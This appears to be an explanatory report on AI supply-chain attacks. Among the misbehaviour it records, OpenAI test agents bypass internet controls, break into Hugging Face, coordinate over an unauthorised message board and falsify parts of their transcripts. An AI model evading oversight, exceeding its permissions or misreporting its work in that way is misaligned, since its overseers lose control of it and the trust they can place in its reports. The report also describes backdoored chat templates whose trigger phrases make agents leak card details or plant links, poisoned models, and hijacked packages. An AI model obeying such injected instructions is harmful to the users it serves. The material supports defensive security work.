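Without the trigger, the altered template gives the model exactly the same text as the original. The weights are also unchanged, so the model behaves as it normally would. A backdoor in the weights can only approximate that normal behaviour. When the trigger is present, the template inserts the hidden instruction ahead of the company's own instructions, in the part of the text that models learn to treat as authoritative, and the attack works if the model follows it.

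Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion weights. They asked each model 500 factual questions using both the original and the altered template, each with and without the trigger. The hidden instruction told the model to give plausible but wrong answers. Average accuracy fell from 89.6% with the original template and no trigger to 14.8% with the altered template and the trigger. The trigger alone or the altered template alone made hardly any difference.

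The largest models were often the easiest to manipulate. In the Llama family, accuracy under attack was 19.2% for the smallest model and 0.2% for the largest. Qwen3-4B was the most resistant, answering 67.6% of questions correctly. The researchers suggest that better instruction-following makes a model easier to attack this way, but they have not shown that it is the cause.

Another hidden instruction made models include the attacker's web address in their answers. The average success rate was 91% when the address was visible, 81% when it was in a hidden comment, and about 67% when it was encoded. None of the models produced the address without the trigger.

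The choice of inference software made little difference. The researchers ran three of the models on llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, and accuracy with the trigger stayed below 10% in every combination. This is unsurprising because each program runs the same template before passing the prompt to the model.

The researchers also tried the attack on agents. In one demonstration, ordinary wording on a mock shop's checkout page triggered a shopping agent to send the fictional customer's card details to the researchers' server. The agent did this in all four trials, then completed the purchase normally. With only four trials, the true success rate could still be about 47%. In another demonstration, a coding agent inserted a link to an outside script into a web application and did not mention it when explaining its work.

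Fogel and colleagues also did 3,868 runs across two established sets of agent tests, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench. The altered template contained an instruction for the agent to perform an unwanted action in AgentDojo and to use the attacker's tool in Agent Security Bench.

| Model | AgentDojo, with trigger | Agent Security Bench, no trigger | Agent Security Bench, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
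| Mistral-8B | 60.9% | 3.5% | 83.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68.9% | 15.0% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.2% | 7.0% | 15.8% |

Without the trigger, the success rate in AgentDojo was at most 0.8%. The attack was reliable for only some models and tasks, although the researchers describe it as reliable. On Agent Security Bench, two of the three models usually ignored the hidden instruction. Qwen3-8B's low score in AgentDojo may not mean it is safer, because it rarely refused the instruction outright. Many of its failures occurred because it lost track of the instruction or ran out of space while reasoning.

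Defences that mark or separate text that comes from tools and web pages made little difference, because the hidden instruction came from the template. Warning the model about injected instructions reduced the attack's success rate on Mistral-8B from 83.0% to 36.2%, but the agent then failed all its legitimate tasks, which makes this defence impractical.

The researchers uploaded several altered GGUF files to Hugging Face, and the site's scanners flagged none of them. They had reported the problem in June 2025, and Hugging Face replied that it was not a vulnerability in its platform. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models on personal computers, said users were responsible for deciding which models to trust.

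A company can compare a downloaded template line by line with the developer's official one, or ignore the bundled template and load a copy it has reviewed. Fogel and colleagues warn that comparing every template on a hub this way would produce too many false alarms, because many organisations change templates for legitimate reasons. They suggest searching for templates that check the user's words and then insert an instruction, though an attacker can disguise this pattern.

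Reviewing all the templates by hand may be practical. Fogel and colleagues found only 3,130 distinct templates among the 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face. At ten minutes each, one person could read them all in about 520 hours, or 13 working weeks. After that, Hugging Face would need to review only new templates.

### The five models found in November 2026

The malicious models that Düzgün found on Hugging Face all had altered templates. Düzgün, who publishes as Malspark, scanned the hub on 26 November. Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that 226,310 of the 3,273,389 repositories contained GGUF files, with a total of 2.56 petabytes of weights. Düzgün's tool can check a file remotely by reading its beginning and end, without downloading the whole model. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model*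 (2026) adds that the scan covered 572,184 chat templates, which Düzgün analysed without running them.

Two accounts had uploaded the five models, which had 2,428 downloads between them by 27 November.

| Account | Malicious models | Downloads | What the attacker added | What had to happen next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mir2k | 2 | 1,946 | Windows malware after the weights, and later an altered template | The user ran a command that the model printed |
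| timdedid | 3 | 482 | An altered template | An agent obeyed the template and ran a script |

A GGUF file lists where each block of weights begins, and the loading software never reads beyond the last block. Mir2k put a Windows program after that block. This did not affect the model, and loading the model did not start the program. The templates were harmless until 26 November, when Mir2k replaced them with versions that made the model begin every answer with a command. Pasting the command into a Windows terminal would extract the program from the model file and start it. The malware could steal passwords, record keystrokes, take webcam pictures and mine cryptocurrency.

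The attack in the timdedid models required less action from the user. All three were copies of the same small Qwen model. When a user's message contained a short phrase common in questions, their template added a false system instruction telling an agent to download and run a script. If the agent could run commands without approval, the user only had to ask a question containing that phrase. Düzgün did not recover the malware that the script would have installed.

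In both campaigns, the attackers did not need to change the model's weights. Düzgün's tool can make a copy of such a file with identical weights but without the altered template and added data, which stops the attack. The timdedid template fits the definition of a backdoor because it had a trigger, but someone who examined only the weights would have missed it. These cases support the idea that attackers prefer easier methods as long as those methods work. Nobody has linked either account to a known hacking group.

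Reports differ on when Mir2k uploaded its models. According to ThreatRoundup, the account created 14 repositories on 22 November, 12 of them empty and named after models that people expected soon. Faisal gives 22 and 24 November for the two malicious models. HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告* (2026), which summarises a report by the Japanese site Gigazine, gives 14 and 16 November, perhaps because the number of repositories was mistaken for a date. HeadTopics and ThreatRoundup both give 26 November as the date the templates changed.

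Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before the 26th received the malware but not the template that helped to start it. Whichever of these dates is used, the models were available for longer with the harmless template than with the altered one before Düzgün's count on the 27th, so many of the 1,946 downloads were probably of the earlier version. A company that had set its software to use only the earlier version would not have received the new template. The more than 2,400 "victims" in the title of Düzgün's post are downloads, and nobody has published a count of infected computers.

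Total downloads had reached 2,807 when Hugging Face finished removing the models on 29 November, according to 黃. Some of the extra 379 downloads may have come from researchers who had read about the case. Also on 29 November, KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found one of the timdedid files still available from Ollama, with 173 downloads. KIberblick identified the file by its fingerprint without downloading the model.

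### What file scanners check

Hugging Face runs several scanners on each upload. They compare files with known malware, look for dangerous functions in pickle files and examine model formats for other ways to run code. A warning does not prove that someone meant harm. ReversingLabs notes that a pickle file can contain Python code for legitimate reasons.

Security companies' published figures can sound more alarming than they are. One example is the 2024 count of more than 100 malicious files on Hugging Face. According to an Ars Technica report carried by HITB (2024), JFrog found roughly 100 uploads that performed hidden and unwanted actions, but described only 10 as "truly malicious". Most of the others seemed to be harmless demonstrations by researchers or curious users.

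Scanners also miss real attacks. ThreatRoundup reports that neither antivirus software nor pickle scanners flagged the five models Düzgün found. The malware in one of the Mir2k files was compressed, which hid the features that scanners recognise, but the uncompressed malware in the other file also went undetected.

Düzgün's total of five is also a minimum, because the scan covered one hub on one day and looked mainly for altered templates and data added after the weights. The total does not include JFrog's 13 repositories because Hugging Face had disabled them two days before the scan.

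None of these scanners can detect a backdoor in the weights. A file with the seven-neuron edit by Zeng and colleagues would pass them all, because the edit adds no code and doesn't change the file format.

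## Attacks on AI software packages and their release systems

A company that has checked every file in a model's repository can still install malware along with the software that runs the model. That software comes from package registries, where attackers can publish a malicious version of a library under the same name as the safe ones. In 2026 attackers twice published malicious versions of LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that passes requests from a company's programs to the AI models they use.

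### How a release reaches its users

Developers usually keep an open-source library's source code in a public GitHub repository. They can turn on branch protection, which stops people from changing the main copy of the code without a review. To publish a new version, they label the current code with a version tag and start a release pipeline, a series of automated steps that run on a temporary computer called a runner. The runner fetches the source code, installs the tools it needs, tests the library and packs it into the files that users install.

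The pipeline must then prove to the registry that it may publish under the library's name. Traditionally it uses a token, a long password that the maintainers store in the pipeline's settings. PyPI also offers trusted publishing, which needs no stored token. The maintainers tell PyPI which pipeline publishes the library, and PyPI gives that pipeline a short-lived credential for each release.

PyPI checks that the uploader has permission, but not that the package matches the public source code. Someone who steals a maintainer's token can therefore publish a package containing code that appears nowhere on GitHub. The release looks like a normal update to users because it has the usual name and the next version number.

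Programmers install a library by giving its name to an installer such as pip. Unless they pin the library by naming an exact version, pip normally installs the newest compatible one. It also installs the library's dependencies, so a company may receive LiteLLM without asking for it. Many companies repeat this process automatically whenever they build their own software, with nobody watching each installation.

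Malware in a Python package can run even if the victim never uses the package, because the package can add startup files that Python reads every time it starts, whatever program the victim is running. Since pip is a Python program, using it to remove the package starts the malware again.

### Why attackers want AI libraries

LiteLLM lets programmers use one format for requests to more than 100 language models, and it needs keys for the companies that provide those models. *Three’s a Crowd* (2026), from the security company Wiz, reports that the library was present in 36% of the cloud environments in Wiz's data. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* cites a warning from another security company, Socket, that an infected copy can run alongside model-provider keys, cloud accounts and database credentials.

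A thief can easily make money from a stolen API key for an AI model, because the provider bills the key's owner for whatever the thief runs. Security companies call this LLMjacking. A stolen cloud key can be worth more, since it may give access to the company's data and servers.

Hackers who reach a company's internal AI systems could also use the company's own models and tools to find sensitive documents and copy them out, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026). Google describes no case of this happening.

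Gateways can also expose keys by accident. In a report dated 18 March 2026, LiteLLM (2026) described a bug that could write customers' keys in plain text to its logs, where some administrators could read them. Six days later, attackers published the first malicious release.

### March 2026: a security scanner gives away the token

The first LiteLLM attack began with Trivy, an open-source scanner that checks software for known weaknesses. Akamai (2026) reports that hackers exploited a badly configured workflow in Trivy's GitHub repository to steal an access token. About three weeks later, on 19 March, they used the token to redirect 76 of the 77 version tags of Trivy's GitHub component to malicious code. Projects that used those tags then downloaded malware, even if they had been using the same version for months.

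LiteLLM's release pipeline automatically installed Trivy, a scanner LiteLLM had added to make its releases safer. According to Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026), the malicious scanner could read anything on the runner, including the tokens for publishing to PyPI.

On 24 March, TeamPCP, a criminal group that emerged in late 2025, uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says early evidence suggested that the group had bypassed the official pipeline and uploaded the packages directly. The malware collected passwords, cloud keys and other secrets, encrypted them and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. In version 1.82.7 the malware was in the gateway's server code, so programs that used only other parts of the library might never have run it.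 Version 1.82.8 added a startup file.

That startup file also caused an unintended performance problem that exposed the attack, much as a similar problem had exposed the XZ backdoor. Callum McMahon, an engineer at FutureSearch, noticed that his computer had stopped responding. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that the malware started a new Python process, which read the startup file and started another, until the computer ran out of memory.

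Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, starting at 10:39 UTC. Wiz gives a similar end time, 11:25, but says the packages appeared at about 8:30. lilMONSTER (2026), a security consultancy, cites a figure of 2 hours 32 minutes from PyPI's report, which supports the earlier start. Download counts differ too. BestHub's *LiteLLM Compromised in 46 Minutes* gives 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, while lilMONSTER gives more than 119,000 for LiteLLM and a second package, Telnyx, combined. A longer exposure would explain at least part of the difference.

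BestHub also reports that 2,337 packages on PyPI listed LiteLLM as a direct dependency, and 2,054 of them (88%) accepted the malicious version because they set no upper limit on LiteLLM's version. Companies that ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, which bundles the program with everything it needs, were safe because the image used pinned versions.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) confirms that the token had leaked through Trivy. LiteLLM stopped publishing, replaced its maintainers' credentials and hired Google's Mandiant to investigate. It also checked 20 earlier PyPI releases against their source code and found that they matched. On 30 March it released a clean version from a rebuilt pipeline.

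Much of the stolen data turned up months later. In August the security company Hudson Rock said it had obtained a 153-gigabyte archive with 433,909 files. Hudson Rock linked 118,829 sets of data from runners to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of AWS, Samsung and Cisco. There were more than two sets for each of the 46,996 downloads BestHub counted. One installation could have sent data several times, because the startup file ran whenever Python started.

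CloudSEK studied a similar collection and counted almost 2,500 organisations, but stressed that it was measuring exposure, not confirmed break-ins. The owners were hard to identify. In one case an email address pointed to the broadcaster SiriusXM, but the server names belonged to its subsidiary AdsWizz. Many files named no company, so some victims may not know that their keys were stolen.

### October 2026: attackers take over the pipeline

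After March, LiteLLM adopted safeguards that would have made the same attack much harder, since a stolen PyPI token would no longer have been enough to carry it out. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* describes a private repository for releases, trusted publishing, signed Docker images and an approval step that only one account could perform, from a particular laptop in the office.

The second attack began on 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM mistakenly published a settings file on GitHub that contained the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. The team noticed quickly, removed the file from view and marked the exposed keys for cancellation. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports, based on LiteLLM's analysis, that nobody cancelled the master key.

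An unknown attacker used it 136 days later, on 10 October. The agent system held a GitHub token so that agents could propose changes to code. This required only limited permissions, but the token belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and carried all of the owner's permissions. The attacker used the token to run workflows that captured two engineers' tokens, and then deleted the records of those runs. The attacker now had access through three people's accounts and waited 11 days.

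The rest took one morning.

| Time on 21 October (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:08–11:08 | The attacker overrides branch protection and changes the release pipeline |
| 11:39 | The pipeline publishes LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI |
| 11:46 | Malicious Docker images appear |
| 11:53 | The attacker deletes the pipeline's records |
| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf of the security company Upwind reports the attack |
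| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the release |
| 14:20 | The last affected Docker labels are removed or point to clean images |

The attacker made a small change to the pipeline so that it fetched code from Berri-AI/litellm, a look-alike of LiteLLM's repository, BerriAI/litellm, with an added hyphen. The pipeline then ran as normal on the wrong source code. PyPI accepted the package because it came from the pipeline that LiteLLM had registered as trusted. The Docker images had valid signatures for the same reason.

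The laptop requirement might still have stopped the release, but LiteLLM had relaxed it that week to publish fixes more often. Any two engineers could now start and approve a release, and the attacker used two engineers' tokens, one for each step. LiteLLM has not said whether the attacker knew about the change or was lucky with the timing.

In a post on 21 October, LiteLLM first suspected that the attacker had taken the tokens from the logs of an internal LiteLLM server, where Anthropic's Claude Code could sometimes leave them. Several news reports repeated this explanation. LiteLLM has kept the post online as a record, but says parts of it were wrong and that its analysis of 23 October replaces it.

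### What the package contained

The public source code for version 1.107.0 was clean. ITmedia (2026) reports that GMO Flatt Security, a Japanese company, compared it with the package on PyPI and found that the package had three extra files. Two of them made the malware run whenever Python started. The unpacked code was about 1,200 lines long, with 16 modules for collecting different kinds of secrets.

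Anyone who checked where the package came from could also have seen the look-alike name, which Socket found in the build records for the Docker image. A build attestation, a signed statement about how an artefact was built, helps in a case like this only if someone checks that it names the right repository.

The malware looked for cloud keys, saved browser passwords and the login files of four AI products, including Claude and Codex. It also tried to read the database in which a LiteLLM gateway stores its provider keys. Socket's researchers cautioned that this code showed what the attacker wanted but did not prove that it had worked on any particular gateway.

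Another part of the malware checked a file on GitHub every hour for the address of further code to run. The file was empty when Socket looked on 21 October, but the attacker could have added an address later to run new code on any machine still infected.

The attacker began using the stolen keys about four and a half hours after the malware sent them. Wiz saw the attacker test which AWS keys still worked and whether they gave access to the AI models that Amazon hosts. In a few cases, the attacker then listed the victim's user accounts and permissions. Replacing the keys the next day would have been too late to prevent this.

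### How many copies people downloaded

Socket puts LiteLLM's downloads at about 23 million a week. The malicious version was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23, or 104 minutes, and a week has 10,080 minutes. If downloads arrived at a steady rate and every one of them took the newest version, the number of malicious downloads would have been

23,000,000 × 104 / 10,080 ≈ 237,000.

The real number was roughly a fifth of the calculated figure. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) cites Wiz's count of about 49,000, based on public download data.

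Pinning probably explains most of the difference. Installing a program pinned to version 1.106.2 downloads that version even when newer ones exist, and each download still counts towards the 23 million. Other libraries may also restrict which versions of LiteLLM can be installed.

Assuming a steady rate could make the estimate too high or too low. The attack took place around midday in Europe on a Wednesday, when automated builds are probably busier than at night or on a Sunday, so 237,000 is an upper bound only for average traffic.

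A similar calculation for March gives a higher share, 46%. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026), on Mozilla.ai's blog, reports over 95 million downloads of the library a month, or about 2,200 a minute. That is roughly 101,000 over 46 minutes, and BestHub counted 46,996. The result agrees with lilMONSTER's statement that 40–50% of users did not pin their versions. More users may have pinned LiteLLM after the first attack, which would help explain the lower share in October, but the comparison is weak because the March exposure time is uncertain.

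As with the models on Hugging Face, download counts don't measure the number of victims. A build system may download the same package many times in an hour, and security companies download new packages to scan them. But a company can also download a package once and copy it to hundreds of machines. The PyPI count also excludes downloads of the Docker images, which were available for 154 minutes.

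### What would have protected users

The safe way to install LiteLLM differed between the two attacks. In March, the official Docker image was clean because the attackers had only a PyPI token. In October, they controlled the pipeline that built both the package and the image. Customers who used LiteLLM's separate private registry for companies were unaffected.

Pinning to an older version worked both times, and waiting to install new releases would have worked too. GMO Flatt Security says nobody who used its package filter was harmed in October, because the filter holds back new PyPI releases for three days. PyPI quarantined both sets of malicious LiteLLM packages within hours, so even a one-day delay would have been enough.

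Delaying installation of new releases also holds back urgent security fixes, and it relies on someone else finding the malware during the wait. In October a security researcher reported the attack 27 minutes after the release, which suggests that specialists can find malware without ordinary users installing the package first. In March, however, the discovery depended on a user whose computer crashed.

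In July, PyPI announced that it no longer accepts new files for releases more than 14 days old (quoted in Willison, 2026). Without this rule, someone with a stolen token could add a malicious file to an old version that careful users had pinned. The rule would not have stopped either LiteLLM attack, because both used new version numbers.

In mid-November, LiteLLM switched from signing its Docker images with a stored key to keyless signing, in which the pipeline receives a temporary key for each release. This removes another secret that an attacker could steal. However, the October attacker did not need to steal the signing key, because the pipeline did the signing.

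### Microsoft's agent framework, and an earlier case

On 17 November 2026, someone published two malicious versions of agent-framework, Microsoft's official Python package for building AI agents. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that the malware again ran from a startup file. The rest of the framework worked normally, so users had no obvious reason to suspect a problem.

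PyPI quarantined the first version, 1.26.1, but the attacker then uploaded 1.26.2. Removing a bad release does not help much if the attacker can still publish another. In the second version, the attacker restored the Microsoft code that the first had changed and moved the malware's startup hook to a file with an innocuous name.

The package had 192,534 downloads a month, about one five-hundredth as many as LiteLLM. But its malware went further in one respect, by requesting new access tokens from cloud services for the infected machine as well as copying stored passwords and keys. The security company StepSecurity points out that replacing stored passwords does not cancel tokens already issued. It also says there is no confirmation that the requests succeeded.

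Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder told Help Net Security that a build system that can request new tokens "is itself a credential". He recommends deleting build machines after each job, using credentials that expire within an hour, and blocking connections to unapproved addresses. Malware on such a machine would then find few secrets and could not easily send them out.

Nobody has publicly explained how the attacker obtained the right to publish Microsoft's package. The malware sent its data to webhook.site, which the October attacker had also used to collect GitHub tokens. Anyone can use that service, so the overlap is only weak evidence that the same person carried out both attacks.

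In December 2024, attackers compromised the release pipeline of Ultralytics, a popular image recognition library, and PyPI published an analysis of the attack. According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, they used script injection in GitHub's automation system, in which an outsider submits text that a workflow mistakenly treats as a command. The malicious releases mined cryptocurrency on users' computers. Mining is often noticed because it uses so much computing power. Credential theft is harder to notice, and the thief can use the stolen credentials elsewhere.

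### Were the attackers after AI?

An attack on an AI library may not be aimed at AI in particular. Google's report presents TeamPCP as an example of hackers who have begun targeting AI environments. Trend Micro also studied the March campaign, but says it did not specifically target AI infrastructure and reached LiteLLM as it spread through developers' tools.

The order of events favours Trend Micro's account. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign from Trivy to npm packages, then a Checkmarx code scanner, then LiteLLM and finally Telnyx, a package for telephone and messaging services. Only LiteLLM was an AI product. TeamPCP seems to have used whichever publishing tokens it found, though it may well have welcomed LiteLLM's.

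In another, even less selective campaign in May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, according to LiteLLM, which checked whether it was affected. One of the PyPI packages was the official library of the French AI company Mistral. LiteLLM was not affected because it contacts Mistral's service directly instead of installing that library.

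The October attack on LiteLLM looks more deliberate. The attacker entered through a system for running AI agents, wrote code to read provider keys from LiteLLM's database, and soon tested stolen keys on AI models. The malware also collected ordinary cloud keys and browser passwords, so model access was probably one of several aims. The November malware collected login files for Hugging Face, but most of its targets were not specific to AI.

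Google reports that the most advanced models "remain highly resilient to direct compromise", but that the libraries and connectors around them can be vulnerable. By "resilient", Google means that attackers had found no breakthrough way past the models' core security. But its report doesn't describe any tests of models for hidden triggers.

### Criminals and state-linked groups

Google calls TeamPCP a cybercrime actor and tracks it as UNC6780. It reports that the group claimed responsibility for the March attacks, used a credential stealer Google calls SANDCLOCK, and made money from the stolen credentials through partnerships with ransomware and extortion groups. Mandiant, which Google owns, investigated many of the break-ins. Google had data from victims' systems as well as the group's claim, which would be weak evidence alone because hackers exaggerate.

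No one has publicly identified the attackers behind the October release or agent-framework attacks. Stolen keys were tested on AI models, which suggests that the attackers wanted to use or resell computing power.

A financial motive does not rule out a government either, because North Korean state groups also steal money. On 31 March 2026, a week after the first LiteLLM attack, hackers took over the account of a maintainer of Axios, a JavaScript library for sending web requests, and published malicious versions on npm. Google attributed the attack to UNC1069, a financially motivated group linked to North Korea, based on overlaps in the servers and on malware that the group had used in an earlier form. Microsoft also blamed a North Korean group, which it calls Sapphire Sleet. The attribution to North Korea is fairly strong because both companies made it.

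Axios is a general-purpose library, and many of its users do not work on AI. Mastra, also on npm, is a framework for building AI agents, and security researchers have linked a compromise of it to North Korea as well. The Mastra case is more relevant to AI developers, but it does not show that the hackers wanted anything specific to AI, because programmers who build agents keep the same kinds of cloud keys and cryptocurrency wallets on their computers as other programmers do.

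The evidence is weaker for OceanLotus, a hacking group that researchers usually link to Vietnam. Kaspersky found malicious packages on PyPI that resembled earlier OceanLotus malware and said the two may be connected. Similar code can also mean that two groups share a supplier or that one copied the other. The hackers uploaded the packages under new names and presented them as small general-purpose tools. They did not need to break into anyone's release pipeline, but they had to persuade programmers to install unfamiliar packages.

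## Attacks on model hubs, serving software and agent add-ons

A company that installs only clean libraries still has to download its model, run it and equip its agent with tools. Attackers have targeted all three steps, and where they get in determines how much control they gain over the model's weights.

### Abandoned account names

Hugging Face identifies each model by its publisher's account name followed by the model's name. Programmers write this pair into their code, and the loading library fetches whatever it finds at that address. If an organisation deletes its account, anyone can register the name again. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) of Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed how an attacker could use this to put their own model at an address that existing code still loads from.

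If a publisher simply deletes its account, programs that try to download its model get an error, which at least gives the programmers a chance to notice that the publisher has gone. If a stranger then registers the old account name and uploads a model under the old model name, the programs start working again, but with the stranger's model.

They get no such warning if the publisher moved its models to another account before deleting the old one, as might happen when one company buys another. Hugging Face forwards requests from the old address to the new one, so programs keep working. But if a stranger registers the old name and recreates the model there, the forwarding stops and the programs fetch the stranger's version without interruption.

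Some users were exposed without visiting Hugging Face. Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services for running models, offer many Hugging Face models in their catalogues. Saraf and Balassiano found models in both catalogues whose publishers had deleted their Hugging Face accounts. For each service, they re-registered one of the deleted account names and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their servers. When they deployed the model through Google's service, they gained access to an isolated environment with limited permissions. Through Microsoft's service, they gained the permissions of the customer's model server, which an attacker could use as a way into the rest of the customer's cloud account.

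Google had put a green tick beside models it had checked would run on its service, but the tick did not confirm that a model's account still belonged to the original publisher. Kaggle, a data science site that Google owns, also listed several models with abandoned names, and thousands of projects on GitHub referred to such models.

Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans its catalogue daily and blocks models whose publishers have disappeared. An attacker who registered a missing publisher's name between two scans might still avoid the block, unless Google also checks whether the account has a new owner. When Saraf and Balassiano published their findings in September 2025, they considered the general problem unsolved. They described no attacks other than their own demonstrations.

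An attacker who takes over a name has complete control over the weights published under it. The researchers used ordinary malicious code, but an attacker could upload a copy of the original model with a backdoor added, and users would see it perform as before. The attacker would need the original weights, which many people may have kept if the model was open-weight. The main limit is that attackers can only take over abandoned names, so they can't replace the current models of active developers this way.

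Users can protect themselves by pinning a model to a commit, a saved version of the repository with its own fingerprint. A stranger's repository won't contain that version, so the download fails. A company can also keep its own copy of the model. Saraf and Balassiano recommend searching code for model names, including in comments and default settings, where programmers might not think to look.

### OpenAI's agents inside Hugging Face

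An attacker can also break into the hub itself instead of taking over an abandoned name. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that during cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, the models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release.

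*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their test, ExploitGym. Wijk and colleagues examined the agents' transcripts and thought the stronger motive was to learn how the automated scorer worked, because many agents had impossible tasks. Under either explanation, the agents had little reason to change other people's models, though a human intruder with the same access might have had one.

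Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. The disclosure reported access to some internal datasets and several credentials. Later accounts describe a much deeper intrusion. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 servers that process datasets and gained administrator access to a Hugging Face cluster, a group of machines managed together. They also downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for cloud services, the internal network and the staff messaging system.

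Customers' data was less affected. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a timeline Hugging Face published on 27 July, according to which the agents accessed the contents of five customer datasets, all with names and files that suggested a connection to the tests. Hugging Face had reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agents took over four and a half days, but they were inside its own systems for only about two and a half of those days, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

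### Whether the agents could have changed public models

The agents could probably have changed some public models without breaking into Hugging Face. On 10 July one of them found 14 users' access tokens in a public dataset on the hub. OpenAI says the agent confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform, then shared the tokens with other agents. Anyone with a write token can replace model files in the repositories it covers. The possible damage depended on whose accounts they were and what those accounts had published.

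The break-in may have opened a second route by letting the agents replace models in their owners' names. They stole material that Hugging Face used to sign access tokens, and one agent used a forged token to download a private file from a user's account. The use OpenAI describes was a download, so it does not show whether forged tokens also allowed changes.

The agents could also change some of Hugging Face's source code. On 13 July they modified a private repository, proposed the change in a draft request and triggered the repository's automated tests. OpenAI reports that the request was closed and the branch deleted without a merge, release or deployment. Hugging Face also maintains the Transformers library. A malicious release of it would reach users the same way as the hijacked libraries described earlier, without any change to a model.

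Hugging Face's evidence that its public models were not altered differs from its evidence about software. It compared the fingerprints of container images, such as Docker images, and published packages with the expected values and found that they matched, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. For public models, datasets and Spaces (small applications that run on the hub), the July disclosure reported no evidence of tampering, a finding that depends on the quality of the records Hugging Face had.

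The records were extensive but hard to read. Hugging Face combined its own logs with logs the agents had left on an outside machine. Commercial AI models refused to analyse the attack commands, so the company ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and that finding the rest required decoding the agents' messages. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated at OpenAI, which were separate from Hugging Face's platform logs. All the falsification they saw was on a small scale.

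Checking every public model by fingerprint would be harder than checking the company's own software, because other people own the millions of repositories and change them for legitimate reasons. But Hugging Face keeps a history of each repository, so a change made with a stolen token should appear there, and the publisher could recognise it as unauthorised. If someone replaced a stored file without adding to the history, the file should no longer match its recorded fingerprint. Publishers can therefore check their own models against the copies they uploaded.

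The accounts seem to disagree about the source code. noze says Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits or branches, while OpenAI later described a modified private repository and a deleted branch. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes the finding more narrowly, saying that no unauthorised change "shipped", meaning reached users. Read that way, both accounts can be true. The article also warns that the agents could have had write access even without a malicious release.

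Outside checks were limited. In its account of the July timeline, noze notes that this was the victim's own report, not independent confirmation. Wijk and colleagues later studied the agents' behavior but did not try to confirm OpenAI's technical report. The agents still probably did not tamper with many models, since they had no clear motive and two companies investigated from opposite ends of the attack. A few changes made through stolen user tokens would be harder to rule out. Hugging Face advised all its users to replace their tokens and review recent activity on their accounts.

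The agents altered a store of downloaded software inside OpenAI so that a request for a trusted container image could return their own version. One agent was trying to use the altered version to complete its test. OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that any other task had fetched or run the false image. A program that requested the image by its correct name would have received the wrong file, as can happen with an abandoned account name.

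The clean-up was large even without altered models. SANS, a security training organisation, says Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure.

### Ray and Langflow

The safety of a downloaded model also depends on the software that trains or runs it. Attackers have repeatedly exploited Ray, an open-source program that spreads heavy computing across many machines. In March 2024 the security company Oligo described one such campaign, which it called ShadowRay. The attackers exploited Ray's lack of authentication, which let anyone who could reach a cluster's control service over the network submit jobs to it. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, disputed that this was a flaw, because it designed Ray to run only inside a protected network.

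Many users had not protected their Ray servers. Oligo found thousands exposed to the internet and evidence that attackers had broken into hundreds over at least seven months. The attackers used them to mine cryptocurrency, a task suited to the powerful processors in AI clusters. The machines also held database passwords and access tokens, including tokens for OpenAI and Hugging Face. In November 2025 Oligo reported a second campaign, again mainly for mining, and counted more than 230,000 exposed Ray servers, whether or not attackers had broken into them.

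Companies use Ray to train models, so an intruder who can submit jobs to a Ray cluster may be able to alter the training data, the training program or the saved weights. Oligo warned of this danger but did not report that anyone had altered a model. It found cryptocurrency miners, connections back to the attackers and exposed credentials.

Langflow is a tool for building AI agents by connecting blocks on a screen. In 2025 attackers exploited a code injection flaw that let outsiders run code on a Langflow server without logging in. Langflow's developers fixed the flaw in version 1.3.0, and in May the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to a list of flaws that attackers were known to be using. The search company Censys had found 466 Langflow servers on the internet, so there were far fewer possible victims than for Ray.

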